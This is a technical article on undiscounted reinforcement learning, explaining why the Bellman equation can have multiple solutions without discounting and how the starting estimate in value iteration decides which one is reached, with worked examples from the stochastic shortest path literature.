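# Multiple fixed points and trap states in undiscounted reinforcement learning

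## What does it mean to learn without discounting?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The standard model of this problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an available action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the possible next states, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

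A simple example has an agent in one of two rooms, A and B. From B, it can only walk to A. From A, it can walk to B or leave through an exit to the goal, where the task ends. Leaving gives a reward of +1, and walking between rooms gives 0. The agent only has a choice in A, so the only deterministic policies are to leave or to walk back and forth forever.

The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Most of the theory weights that sum with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps away counts only γ^k times its face value:

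return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent in room A that leaves at once has a return of 1, and an agent in room B, one step further away, has a return of 0.9. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon because it measures how long future rewards still matter. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the horizon is infinite and the return is a plain sum of rewards, called the undiscounted return, which is 1 from either room. If rewards are bounded, the discounted sum is always finite, but the plain sum can be infinite or have no limit.

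### The Bellman equation

Write V*(s) for the best expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. With discounting, these best values satisfy a consistency condition: the value of a state equals the reward for the best action there plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, on average. This is the Bellman equation (in full, the Bellman optimality equation):

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · expected V(next state) ]

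The goal has value 0. In the two-room example the equation comes down to two lines, V(A) = max(1, γV(B)) and V(B) = γV(A).

The right-hand side also defines an update that turns any estimate V into a new estimate, TV. A fixed point, or solution, is an estimate that this update leaves unchanged, so that TV = V. A greedy policy for V takes, in every state, an action that attains the maximum on the right-hand side. In a discounted problem, a greedy policy for V* is optimal. We learn values because correct ones let an agent act optimally by looking only one step ahead.

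Value iteration starts from any estimate and applies the update repeatedly until the estimates stop changing. Policy iteration alternates between computing the value of the current policy and switching to the greedy policy for those values. Both methods require known transition probabilities and rewards.

Q-learning doesn't need that knowledge. For each state s and action a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After the agent takes a in s, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the highest Q in the new state.

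### Why discounting leaves only one solution

Take two estimates, V and W, that differ by at most d in any state, and apply the update to both. For any one action, the reward is the same on both sides and cancels. The expected next values differ by at most d, since an average of differences cannot exceed the largest of them, and the factor γ cuts this to γd. Taking the best action does not widen the gap again: if two lists differ by at most γd entry by entry, so do their maxima. Hence

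‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖,

where ‖·‖ stands for the largest difference over all states. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction.

When γ is below 1, the update has at most one fixed point. If V and W are both fixed points, the update moves neither, so the distance d between them satisfies d ≤ γd, which forces d = 0. The same contraction makes the values converge to the fixed point V*, because the error after k updates is at most γ^k times the starting error. Reducing a starting error d₀ to ε therefore takes at most about ln(d₀/ε)/(1 − γ) updates. Chen and colleagues state this bound for both value iteration and policy iteration. For a starting error of 100 and a target of 0.01, the bound is about 920 updates at γ = 0.99 and 9,200 at γ = 0.999.

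In the two rooms at γ = 0.9, a bad initial estimate slows convergence but doesn't change the final values. Starting from zero, the estimates reach the correct values, 1 and 0.9, in two updates. Starting from 10 for each room, which is far too high, they fall through 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on until exiting becomes the better option in A, and they reach exactly 1 and 0.9 after 23 updates.

When γ = 1, the same argument shows only that ‖TV − TW‖ ≤ ‖V − W‖, so the gap between two estimates cannot grow but may not shrink. The uniqueness proof also fails, because for two fixed points a distance d apart the inequality becomes d ≤ d, which is true for every d.

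*An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991), on which most later work builds, gives an example with one state besides the goal. The paper uses costs, but in terms of rewards, the agent can stay in that state for −1 or leave for −2. If V is the estimated value of the state, the update is TV = max(V − 1, −2). Estimates of 10 and 7 become 9 and 6, so the gap between them stays at 3. The update is not a contraction in any norm.

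### Reasons to drop the discount anyway

Many researchers keep discounting for these benefits alone, but it changes the task. Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, points out that a discounted agent may prefer never to reach its goal. Suppose that an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step it spends circling, and that the only way to the goal gives a single immediate reward of −12. At γ = 0.9, circling forever has a return of −10, which is better than −12, so the optimal policy is to circle forever. At γ = 0.95, circling forever has a return of −20, so the optimal policy is to go to the goal. Whether the agent reaches the goal therefore depends on γ, which has nothing to do with the task. Without discounting, the return from circling forever is −∞, so going to the goal is always better.

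In a second kind of task, the only goal is to maximize the probability of reaching a target. The natural reward is 1 for a run that ever reaches the target and 0 for any other run. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that discounting replaces this 1 with γ^k for a run that first reaches the target at step k, so the objective also depends on speed. For example, at γ = 0.9, a route that succeeds at step 1 with probability 0.8 scores 0.72, while a route that succeeds at step 10 with probability 0.95 scores about 0.33, so the agent takes the riskier route.

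A γ of 0.99 would put the two routes back in the right order, but how close to 1 γ must be depends on the routes' lengths and probabilities, which a learner does not know in advance. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Alur and co-authors that no general translation of such tasks into discounted rewards preserves optimal, or even near-optimal, policies. In 2024, Le and co-authors instead solved a sequence of discounted problems with γ increasing towards 1, which in effect treats γ = 1 as the target.

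Other tasks are episodic, meaning that they end by themselves. The most prominent example today is training language models, which write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), in the standard formulation the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward typically arrives once, when the answer is complete. Practitioners commonly set γ = 1, so the return is the final score, whatever the length of the answer. At γ = 0.999, the return for a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would be only about 37% of its score.

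Some people want a discount because it favours shorter answers. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports training four language models with and without one. On average, the discounted models were as accurate as the others and gave shorter answers, but too strong a discount favoured brevity even where it reduced success.

Language models are an easy case for γ = 1 in one respect, because every action lengthens the text, so no state can recur, and a maximum length ends every episode. γ = 1 is harder to use with an agent that moves around in a world, which can return to an earlier state.

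### Stochastic shortest path problems

The standard setting for undiscounted tasks with a goal is the stochastic shortest path problem. This is a Markov decision process with γ = 1 and a goal state where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward. Finding the shortest route on a map is a deterministic special case, in which the reward for taking each road is minus its length.

According to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, Eaton and Zadeh first posed the problem as one of pursuit, in which the pursuer must intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. Others called it a "first passage" problem or "transient programming". Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis later introduced its current name, the fourth by their count.

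Eaton and Zadeh also introduced the central distinction between terminating policies, which reach the goal with probability 1 from every state, and all other policies. The literature calls terminating policies proper and the others improper.

Hansen explains why the contraction returns if every policy terminates. With finitely many states and actions, there is some number of steps m within which the task ends with at least some fixed positive probability ρ, whatever the agent does. A gap between two estimates matters only in runs that have not ended, so m updates multiply it by at most 1 − ρ. Discounting is a special case of this, because a problem with discount factor γ is equivalent to an undiscounted one in which each step ends the task with probability 1 − γ. Discounting therefore has the same effect as guaranteeing that the task ends.

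Few real tasks come with that guarantee, because an agent that can reach a goal can usually also dawdle. The achievement of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis was to get by with less. Their conditions concern stationary policies, those that apply the same rule at every step, and in terms of reward there are two of them:

- at least one policy terminates;
- every policy that does not terminate earns minus infinity from at least one state.

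On a map, these require that there be a route to the goal from everywhere and that the rewards from going once round any loop add up to less than zero.

Under these conditions, V* is again the only solution of the Bellman equation (with the goal's value fixed at 0), and value iteration converges to it from any starting estimate. A policy is optimal exactly when it is greedy for V*, and at least one optimal policy terminates. Policy iteration also works if it starts from a terminating policy. *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Ho, Singh and Guo, 2026) restates the theorem for rewards and extends the uniqueness result from V to Q.

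The proof of uniqueness relies on the second condition. Let V be any solution and μ a greedy policy for it. Since V solves the equation, for every t, V(s) equals the expected reward that μ collects over the first t steps from s plus the expected value of V at the state it then reaches. If μ did not terminate, the second condition would drive the first term to minus infinity from some state while the other term stayed bounded, so their sum could not remain equal to V(s). So μ terminates, and V is the return of μ.

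Let V′ be a second solution, with greedy policy μ′. By the same reasoning, V′ is the return of μ′. The update takes a maximum over actions, so following μ′ for t steps and then collecting V gives at most V. As t grows, this total tends to the return of μ′, which is V′. Hence V ≥ V′. Swapping the roles of V and V′ gives V′ ≥ V, so V = V′.

The theorem restores the guarantee that value iteration converges to V*, but not the speed of convergence under discounting. In the example with TV = max(V − 1, −2), both conditions hold, since staying forever earns minus infinity, and the only solution is −2. Value iteration started at 10 falls by 1 per update and reaches −2 after 12 updates. Started at 1,000, it needs 1,002. The number of updates grows in proportion to the starting error, whereas under discounting it grew with the logarithm of that error. Hansen adds that without a contraction there is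 generally no easy way to tell from the size of the latest change how far the current estimate is from V*.

All this assumes a finite choice of actions, or a continuity condition in its place. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, illustrate why such an assumption is needed with a classic puzzle about a blackmailer, who may demand any sum u above 0 and up to 1. The victim pays, and the blackmail continues with probability 1 − u². A blackmailer who always demands u can expect 1/u in total. Smaller demands therefore earn more, so there is no best stationary policy, even though every stationary policy terminates.

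The corresponding result for Q-learning took longer. Tsitsiklis published a convergence proof in 1994, but for the most common shortest-path models it relied on assuming that the estimates stay bounded. *On Boundedness of Q-Learning Iterates for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* later proved that they do, with probability 1.

The two-room example satisfies the first condition but not the second, because moving back and forth between A and B forever earns 0 rather than minus infinity. In such problems, the Bellman equation can have infinitely many solutions.

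## When does the Bellman equation have more than one solution?

With γ = 1, the equations for the two rooms become V(A) = max(1, V(B)) and V(B) = V(A). Substituting the second into the first gives V(A) = max(1, V(A)), which holds whenever V(A) is at least 1. So any estimate that gives both rooms the same value c ≥ 1 is a solution. The true value is 1, since no policy can earn more than the +1 for leaving.

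If c = 5, both rooms have a value of 5. From B, the agent can only walk to A, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to a value of 5, so B's value satisfies the Bellman equation. From A, the agent can leave for a reward of 1, or walk to B for a reward of 0 and a value of 5. The larger total is 5, so A's value satisfies the equation too. Each room's value depends on the other's and not on any reward the agent receives.

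The uniqueness proof of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis requires that, for any solution of the Bellman equation, a greedy policy terminates. For the solution with c = 5, a greedy policy can walk back and forth forever, because doing so incurs no penalty.

A greedy agent with c above 1 never leaves and earns nothing. Even at c = 1, the values don't determine which action to take in A, because leaving and walking to B both have value 1.

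If the exit reward is −1 instead of +1, the first equation becomes V(A) = max(−1, V(B)), and the solutions are all c ≥ −1. The agent does best by walking back and forth forever, so V* = 0. The best terminating value, V̂, is the best expected return over terminating policies only, which here is −1. Both V* and V̂ solve the equation. Every other solution, whether between them or above V*, is called a false solution.

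A designer wants V̂ if the −1 is a toll on a delivery that has to be made, and V* if the agent may just as well stay idle. The Bellman equation doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

### One state, one loop, one exit

Bertsekas and Yu reduce the problem to a single state with two actions. In terms of reward, the agent can stay and earn ℓ or leave for the goal and earn e, so the Bellman equation is V = max(ℓ + V, e).

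If ℓ is negative, ℓ + V is smaller than V, so the maximum must be e, and V = e. If ℓ is zero, the equation is V = max(V, e), which any V ≥ e satisfies. If ℓ is positive, ℓ + V is larger than V, so no finite V solves the equation.

| Reward for staying, ℓ | Reward for leaving, e | Finite solutions | V* | V̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | any | V = e | e | e |
| 0 | positive | all V ≥ e | e | e |
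| 0 | 0 | all V ≥ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | negative | all V ≥ e | 0 | e |
| positive | any | none | +∞ | e |

The two versions of the two-room example match the rows with ℓ = 0, one with e positive and the other with e negative. When e is negative, V* lies in the interior of the solution set, with false solutions on both sides.

Policy iteration can fail in the same rows. With ℓ = 0 and e = −1, the policy of leaving has value −1. Staying for one step and then leaving also has value −1, so policy iteration started from leaving finds no improvement and may stop, although staying forever would earn 0. With e = +1, it may oscillate instead. Leaving has value 1, and staying for one step and then leaving ties with it. If the method switches to staying, the new policy earns 0, and the next round switches back. The tie should go to staying when e = −1 and to leaving when e = +1, and Bertsekas and Yu warn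 that the right tie-breaking rule may not be obvious in general.

### The rule for loops

In a deterministic problem, where each action leads to one fixed next state, the sign of the loop returns decides the matter. A loop return is the total reward for going once round a cycle of states. Suppose that the goal is reachable from everywhere, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that V is a finite solution. Take any loop s₁ → s₂ → … → sₙ → s₁ with rewards r₁, …, rₙ. Since V(s₁) is a maximum over actions, it is at least what this particular action offers, and likewise for the other states:

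V(s₁) ≥ r₁ + V(s₂), V(s₂) ≥ r₂ + V(s₃), …, V(sₙ) ≥ rₙ + V(s₁).

Each value appears once on each side of these inequalities, so adding them up cancels the values and leaves 0 ≥ r₁ + … + rₙ. A problem that contains a loop with a positive return therefore has no finite solution.

If all loop returns are negative, the conditions of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis hold, and V* is the only solution.

The remaining case is when the largest loop return is exactly zero. Let x be a non-goal state on a zero-return loop, and suppose we add an exit from x with return M, where M is any number. The best terminating values in this altered problem also solve the original equation. At states other than x, the available actions are unchanged. At x, the value M satisfies the equation even without the added exit, because going once round the loop has zero return and leads back to a state worth M. Each M above the best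 terminating value of x gives a different solution, so in a finite deterministic problem one zero-return loop is enough for infinitely many solutions. The number c in the two-room example corresponds to M.

Random transitions complicate this because an agent may leave a loop by chance. Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, replace the loop with what they call a transition cycle. A transition cycle gives each action a nonnegative weight so that the agent enters every state as often as it leaves. Any action that might end the task must have weight zero, because the probability lost when the task ends never returns to the cycle. The return of the cycle is the weighted sum of the rewards.

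If we multiply the inequality for each action by its weight and add the results, the values still cancel. A transition cycle with a positive return therefore rules out a finite solution. Guillot and Stauffer prove that the search for a best terminating policy is well defined if every state has a path to the goal and no transition cycle has a positive return. A designer who knows the model can check the second condition with linear programming, without first solving the problem.

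### Where V̂ sits among the solutions

Bertsekas and Yu allow random transitions between finitely many states. They assume that at least one policy terminates, that V* is finite, and that the set of actions is finite or satisfies a continuity condition. Under these assumptions, V̂ always solves the Bellman equation.

Their proof subtracts a small amount δ from the reward at every step. For any δ > 0, a policy that never terminates then has value −∞ from some state, so the conditions of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis hold and the altered equation has a single solution. As δ tends to 0, the altered equation tends to the original one and its solution tends to V̂. In the one-state problem with ℓ = 0 and e = −1, for example, the altered equation is V = max(V − δ, −1 − δ), and its only solution, −1 − δ, tends to −1.

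V̂ is also the smallest finite solution. By the same argument as in the uniqueness proof, any finite solution is at least the return of every terminating policy, and therefore at least V̂. So V̂ is the only solution among estimates that do not exceed it in any state, and value iteration started from such an estimate converges to it.

V* can be larger than V̂, but Bertsekas and Yu show that the two are equal if V̂ is nowhere negative. Applying the update k times leaves V̂ unchanged, while applying it k times to an estimate that is zero everywhere gives the best total reward obtainable in k steps. The update preserves order, so if V̂ is at least zero everywhere, it is also at least this k-step total. This is true for every k, so no policy can earn more than V̂ in the long run. The condition holds in the two-room example with an exit reward of +1 and fails with an exit reward of −1. It also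 holds for an agent that receives negative reward while searching for a valuable object and may give up at any time without penalty.

Knowing V̂ exactly may not be enough to act well when there are infinitely many actions. In another example from Bertsekas and Yu, an agent in state 1 picks a number u from 0 to 1, receives reward −u, and moves to state 2 with probability √u. In state 2 it receives reward +1 and terminates. An agent that always picks the same u above 0 receives an average total reward of −√u before it reaches state 2, so its expected return is 1 − √u. This return approaches 1 as u approaches 0, so V̂ and V* both equal 1 in state 1. But because both states have value 1, the estimated return from picking u is 1 − u, and the only greedy choice is u = 0. An agent that always picks 0 never leaves state 1, and its return is 0. With finitely many actions, some terminating policy always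 attains V̂.

### When V* is not a solution

V*, the best value that any policy can achieve, satisfies the Bellman equation in deterministic problems, and in problems with random transitions if the rewards are all nonnegative or all nonpositive. It may not satisfy the equation when transitions are random and rewards have mixed signs.

The counterexample of Bertsekas and Yu has seven states besides the goal. From state 1, the agent moves with equal probability to state 2 or state 5, for no reward. Each of these states begins a loop of three steps:

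- 2 → 3 → 4 → 2, with rewards −1, +2, −1;
- 5 → 6 → 7 → 5, with rewards +1, −2, +1.

The rewards in each loop sum to 0, but the running total never converges. From state 2 it repeats −1, 1, 0, and from state 5 it repeats 1, −1, 0. When the total has no limit, Bertsekas and Yu use the worst value it keeps returning to, which is −1 from either state.

From state 1, the expected total is the average of the two sequences. They move in exactly opposite directions, so their average is 0 at every step and state 1 has value 0. The Bellman equation would require a value of −1, because states 2 and 5 both have value −1. The equation also fails if we use the best recurring level instead of the worst, because states 2 and 5 then have value +1 and state 1 still has value 0.

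So far the agent has had no choices and no way to reach the goal. Bertsekas and Yu add an exit to every state, with a reward below −2 for taking it. This creates a terminating policy, but leaving is never optimal, so V* is unchanged. It still does not solve the Bellman equation, although V̂ does.

The equation fails because the worst level of an average over random outcomes can differ from the average of their worst levels. If the agent could choose between states 2 and 5 but could not randomise, V* would be −1 in state 1 and the equation would hold. Allowing a coin flip raises V* there to 0 and breaks the equation. V̂ is more stable because randomising over actions never improves it.

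How much this matters depends partly on which policies one chooses to allow. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) allows only policies whose running total converges with probability 1, possibly to plus or minus infinity. This rules out going round the two loops forever as a candidate for the best policy.

### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, the Bellman equation can have extra solutions even without loops. Suppose an agent is in a corridor of rooms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At every step it reaches the goal with probability ½ and otherwise moves to the next room, always with reward 0. It has no decisions to make, finishes in two steps on average, and has a return of 0. The Bellman equation is V(n) = ½V(n + 1), and V(n) = c · 2ⁿ solves it for every number c. The extra solutions exist because the value doubles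 with each room, which cancels the halving of the probability that the agent is still in the corridor.

Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, excludes such solutions by considering only functions whose expected value at the agent's current state tends to 0 under every terminating policy. In the corridor, this expected value stays at c · 2ⁿ however many steps the agent takes, so only c = 0 meets the condition. With finitely many states, every finite-valued function meets it.

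His analysis covers problems with no positive rewards. A policy counts as terminating from a state only if the expected number of steps and the expected loss are both finite. Within the restricted class, V* is then the largest nonpositive solution, and V̂ is the smallest. If the rewards are bounded, the class consists of the functions that are bounded wherever V̂ is finite.

In the two rooms with an exit reward of −1, this range contains the solutions that are nowhere positive, which are those with −1 ≤ c ≤ 0, from V̂ to V*. Ruling out positive values doesn't exclude the true value of any policy here, because no policy can have a positive return when no reward is positive. But every false solution between −1 and 0 remains.

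### Rewards built from temporal logic

Extra solutions also arise in a method for teaching agents tasks written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for tasks that involve order and repetition, such as "keep returning to the charger and never enter the stairwell". A standard construction adds a record of the agent's progress to the state and marks some states as accepting. The agent fulfils the task if it visits accepting states infinitely often.

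Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, study a widely used reward for such tasks. It pays 1 − γ_B in each accepting state and nothing elsewhere. The discount factor is γ_B, slightly below 1, in accepting states and γ in all others. With γ = 1, a run that visits accepting states forever collects

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1.

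A run that visits them only n times has a return of 1 − γ_Bⁿ, which is close to 0 if γ_B is close enough to 1. The expected return therefore approximates the probability of fulfilling the task.

Several earlier works allowed γ = 1 in this scheme, and Xuan and colleagues use a three-state example to show what can go wrong. From the first state, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting one, and the agent then stays there forever. The accepting state satisfies V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V, so its value is 1. The non-accepting state satisfies only V = V, so its value can be any number c. If a learner settles on c = 2, it values the non-accepting state more highly and picks the action that is certain to fail.

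The same thing happens in larger problems, in what Xuan and colleagues call a rejecting bottom strongly connected component. This is a set of non-accepting states that the agent, under its current policy, keeps moving among and never leaves. There is no reward or discounting inside the component, so all its states can share any value c. In the two-room example, the exit set a lower bound on c, but a closed component has no exit, so c can also be negative.

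The uniqueness theorem concerns the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, which has no maximum over actions. If γ is below 1, the true values are the only solution. If γ = 1 and there are rejecting components, the true values are the only solution if the learner holds the value of every state in those components at zero. The proof starts with the accepting states, where discounting makes the values unique. From any other state outside the rejecting components, the agent eventually reaches an accepting state or a rejecting component, so the values already fixed determine that state's value.

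The condition is easier to state than to impose on an agent that learns by trial and error, because imposing it requires knowing which states form the rejecting components. These components depend on which transitions are possible under the current policy, so they may change when the policy changes.

### Average reward

Some tasks, such as running a server, have no goal and no natural discount. A common objective for them is the gain ρ, the average reward per step in the long run. When the best gain is the same from every state, the Bellman equation becomes

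ρ + h(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + expected h(next state) ],

where the relative value h(s) measures how much of a head start it is to begin in s. Adding the same constant to every h(s) leaves the equation true, so its solution is never unique.

*Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) treats the lack of a contraction and the non-unique solutions as difficulties of all average-reward problems. The rule for loops helps to explain why. In a deterministic problem where every state can reach every other, the best gain ρ is the highest average reward per step around any loop. Moving ρ to the right-hand side of the equation subtracts it from each reward, so the best loop always has a return of exactly 0, which is the borderline case.

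If the agent can get locked into regions with different gains, one equation is not enough. Zurek and Chen use two, the first for steering towards the best region and the second for the relative values. In the usual pair, the second equation maximizes only over actions that preserve the best achievable gain, and every solution has the correct gain. A modified pair, which is easier to work with, maximizes over all actions in the second equation, but even the gain in a solution may then be wrong.

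A shared constant would do no harm, because greedy actions depend only on the differences between values. In so-called unichain problems, where under each policy the agent ends up in a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, solutions do differ only by a constant. Zurek and colleagues give a two-state example in which they differ by more. In either state, x or y, the agent can stay for 0 or switch to the other for −1. The best gain is 0, and the equations are

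h(x) = max(h(x), h(y) − 1), h(y) = max(h(y), h(x) − 1).

The first equation holds if h(x) ≥ h(y) − 1, and the second if h(y) ≥ h(x) − 1. The solutions are therefore all pairs in which h(x) and h(y) differ by at most 1. One solution is h(x) = 0 and h(y) = 1, although the two states have the same options and their true relative values are equal. The Bellman equation has multiple solutions here even though each state can reach the other.

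In the two-room example, rooms A and B are on the same zero-return loop, which fixes the difference between their values, so choosing one value determines the other. Here, states x and y each have their own zero-return loop, and the loop through both has a return of −2. Their values can therefore be chosen separately, as long as neither is high enough to make switching to that state better than staying in the other.

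The multiple solutions do little harm in this example, because the gain is correct in every solution and a greedy agent switches at most once. But the values would mislead anyone who used them to judge which states are alike, the problem that interests Zurek and colleagues. A bisimulation metric is a distance between states based on how much the rewards available from them can differ. Researchers usually define it as the fixed point of an update, but at γ = 1 that update can also have infinitely many fixed points.

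Zurek and colleagues instead define the distance as the value of a game between two players. The first player picks an action in either state to expose a difference in reward, and the second tries to match it from the other state. The game has a unique value even at γ = 1, though that value may be infinite. The distance between x and y is 0 because the second player can always copy the first. Zurek and colleagues prove that the distance bounds the difference between true relative values. It doesn't bound the difference between the two states' values in an arbitrary solution of the Bellman equation, and here that difference can be as large as 1.

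## How does the starting estimate decide which solution is reached?

When the Bellman equation has many solutions, the starting estimate determines which one value iteration reaches. In the two rooms with an exit reward of +1, one update turns the pair (V(A), V(B)) into (max(1, V(B)), V(A)). From (0, 0), value iteration goes to (1, 0) and then to the correct values, (1, 1), where it stays. From (5, 5), it stays at (5, 5), which satisfies the Bellman equation but gives the wrong values.

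Overestimating just one room can keep the estimates from converging. Starting from (0, 5), they go to (5, 0), (1, 5) and (5, 1), then alternate between the last two pairs forever. Updating one room at a time stops the alternation, but the result then depends on which room is updated first.

With an exit reward of −1, the update replaces (V(A), V(B)) with (max(−1, V(B)), V(A)). From (−5, −5), value iteration goes to (−1, −5) and then settles at (−1, −1), which is V̂. If it starts at (0, 0), it stays there. This is V*, the value of walking back and forth forever. It also stays at (−0.5, −0.5), which is neither V* nor V̂.

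### Why low starts reach V̂

Both runs that began below V̂ ended at V̂. Bertsekas and Yu proved that this happens from every start V₀ that is at most V̂ in every state, provided that at least one policy terminates, V* is finite, and their usual condition on the actions holds.

Let μ be any terminating policy. The proof compares value iteration with T_μ, a simpler update that always uses μ's action instead of the best action. Applying T_μ to V₀ k times gives the expected reward that μ collects in k steps, plus the expected value of V₀ at the state it then reaches. Since μ terminates, the second term tends to 0, so the result tends to the return of μ for any V₀.

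The full update T takes the best action, so it gives at least as much as T_μ. It also preserves order: if one estimate is nowhere above another, the same is true after an update. Since V₀ ≤ V̂ and the update leaves V̂ unchanged, k updates of V₀ cannot exceed V̂. Together,

T_μᵏV₀ ≤ TᵏV₀ ≤ V̂.

The left-hand side tends to the return of μ. This holds for every terminating policy, and the returns of these policies come as close to V̂ as we like, so TᵏV₀ must tend to V̂.

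The lower bound in this argument holds for every starting estimate, so value iteration never settles below V̂. Only the upper bound relies on V₀ ≤ V̂. With a higher starting estimate, the argument no longer guarantees that the estimates fall to V̂, and they can stay at a false solution above it.

### How fast low starts converge

Convergence from below is also fast if some terminating policy attains V̂, which is always true with finitely many actions. Bertsekas and Yu divide the gap in each state by a positive weight and take the largest result as the error. For suitable weights, each update multiplies this error by at most some β < 1.

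Each state can be weighted by the expected number of steps that a best terminating policy needs from there. If N is the largest weight, then β = 1 − 1/N, so N corresponds to the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) under discounting. In the two rooms with an exit reward of +1, the weights are 1 for A and 2 for B, so β = ½. Starting from (0, 0), the weighted error is 1 at first, ½ after one update and 0 after two.

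This also gives a way to tell when to stop, which Hansen found lacking in general. The weighted error before an update is at most N times the largest weighted change that the update makes. Using this bound requires some knowledge of how long the best terminating policy takes, which a designer may not have.

Value iteration can converge much faster from a low start, even when the solution is unique. In the earlier example with TV = max(V − 1, −2), it needs 1,002 updates when it starts at 1,000 but only one when it starts at −1,000. If the reward for leaving were −1,000,000 instead of −2, a start at zero would need a million updates, because each update lowers the estimate by only 1. Bertsekas and Yu therefore recommend low starts for deterministic problems in which every loop return is negative. Computation then grows at a moderate rate with the size of the problem, while from a start at zero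 it can also grow in proportion to the size of the rewards.

For a low starting estimate, they suggest the return of any known terminating policy, or a lower bound on that return. For example, if no reward is below −R and some terminating policy takes at most M steps on average from any state, then −RM is low enough everywhere. If all rewards are nonnegative, zero is low enough.

### Infinitely many states

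With infinitely many states, the starting estimate can also be too low. In the endless corridor described earlier, V̂ is 0 everywhere, but value iteration that starts at the false solution −2ⁿ, which lies below V̂, stays there.

For problems with no positive rewards, Bertsekas excludes such solutions by requiring that a solution's expected value tend to 0 under every terminating policy. He proves convergence to V̂ from every starting estimate below V̂ that meets the same condition. Any starting estimate between cV̂ and V̂, for some constant c ≥ 1, meets it.

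The argument extends to problems without a goal state. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2017) assumes only that the update preserves order and that there is a class of policies whose evaluation doesn't depend on the starting estimate. Bertsekas calls these policies regular, and they replace terminating policies in the argument.

In one of his examples, given here with particular numbers, a quantity x doubles at every step unless the agent pushes it. A push of u changes x to 2x + u and earns a reward of −u². No reward depends on x, so the agent does best by never pushing, and V* = 0, even though x then grows without limit. The regular policies here are those that push in proportion to x and drive it towards 0. The best of them pushes by −1.5x, which halves x at each step, and its return is −3x².

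V* and the best regular value both solve the Bellman equation. If the estimate is −Px² for some P ≥ 0, one update replaces P with 4P/(P + 1). If P starts at 0, the estimate stays at V*. If P starts at 0.01, it rises through about 0.04, 0.15, 0.53, 1.38, 2.32 and 2.80 towards 3. Value iteration therefore reaches the best regular value from every positive P, however close to V* it starts. Starting above the best regular value does no harm in this problem as long as P is positive, whereas in the two rooms with an exit reward of −1, value iteration can get stuck at any pair of equal values between V̂ and V*.

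### Rewards of one sign

A designer who wants V* rather than V̂ can use older results for problems where all rewards have the same sign. Feinberg's survey of undiscounted problems, *Total Reward Criteria*, credits the first comprehensive results for nonnegative rewards to Blackwell, Ornstein and Strauch. Those for nonpositive rewards date back to Strauch's *Negative dynamic programming* (1966). Textbooks such as Puterman's treat the two cases separately. In both cases, the natural starting estimate is zero, because k updates from zero give the best expected total reward obtainable in k steps.

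If no reward is negative, this k-step total can only grow with k. It never exceeds V* and is always at least what any given policy earns in k steps, so it rises to V* however many actions there are. Puterman's "positive-bounded" problems also allow some negative rewards, provided that every state has an action with a nonnegative reward and that the positive rewards alone have a finite expected sum under every policy. Starting from zero works there too, because the first update cannot lower any estimate and, since the update preserves order, no later one can either.

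If no reward is positive, the k-step total never rises as k grows and never drops below V*, but its limit may be above V*. Suppose an agent first chooses a whole number n, then waits n steps for no reward, and finally receives a reward of −1 on reaching the goal. Every choice gives a return of −1, so V* = −1. But for any k, the agent can choose n larger than k and collect a total of 0 over the first k steps, so the first state's estimate stays at 0 at every iteration when value iteration starts from zero.

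In this example, the values of the waiting states converge to −1, so one more update after this infinite sequence would correct the first state. *Transfinite* iteration continues past the limit in this way, as often as necessary, and *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming* proves that it reaches V* in Strauch's general model. An actual program cannot run infinitely many updates and then continue.

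If each state has finitely many actions, value iteration converges to V* from every starting estimate between V* and zero, a classical result that Bertsekas restates. In the two rooms with an exit reward of −1, V* is zero, so zero is the only starting estimate in this range.

When rewards have mixed signs, value iteration from zero may not converge even in a small deterministic problem. Suppose that walking from A to B earns +1, walking back earns −1, and leaving from A earns −5. The update sets (V(A), V(B)) to (max(−5, 1 + V(B)), V(A) − 1). From (0, 0), value iteration alternates forever between (1, −1) and (0, 0). It never reaches V*, which is (0, −1) by the convention of Bertsekas and Yu and solves the equation. From (−10, −10), the estimates go to (−5, −11) and then settle at (−5, −6), which is V̂.

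### Why search and exploration start high

These results favour a low start for anyone who wants the agent to reach the goal. Many efficient planning methods need a high one.

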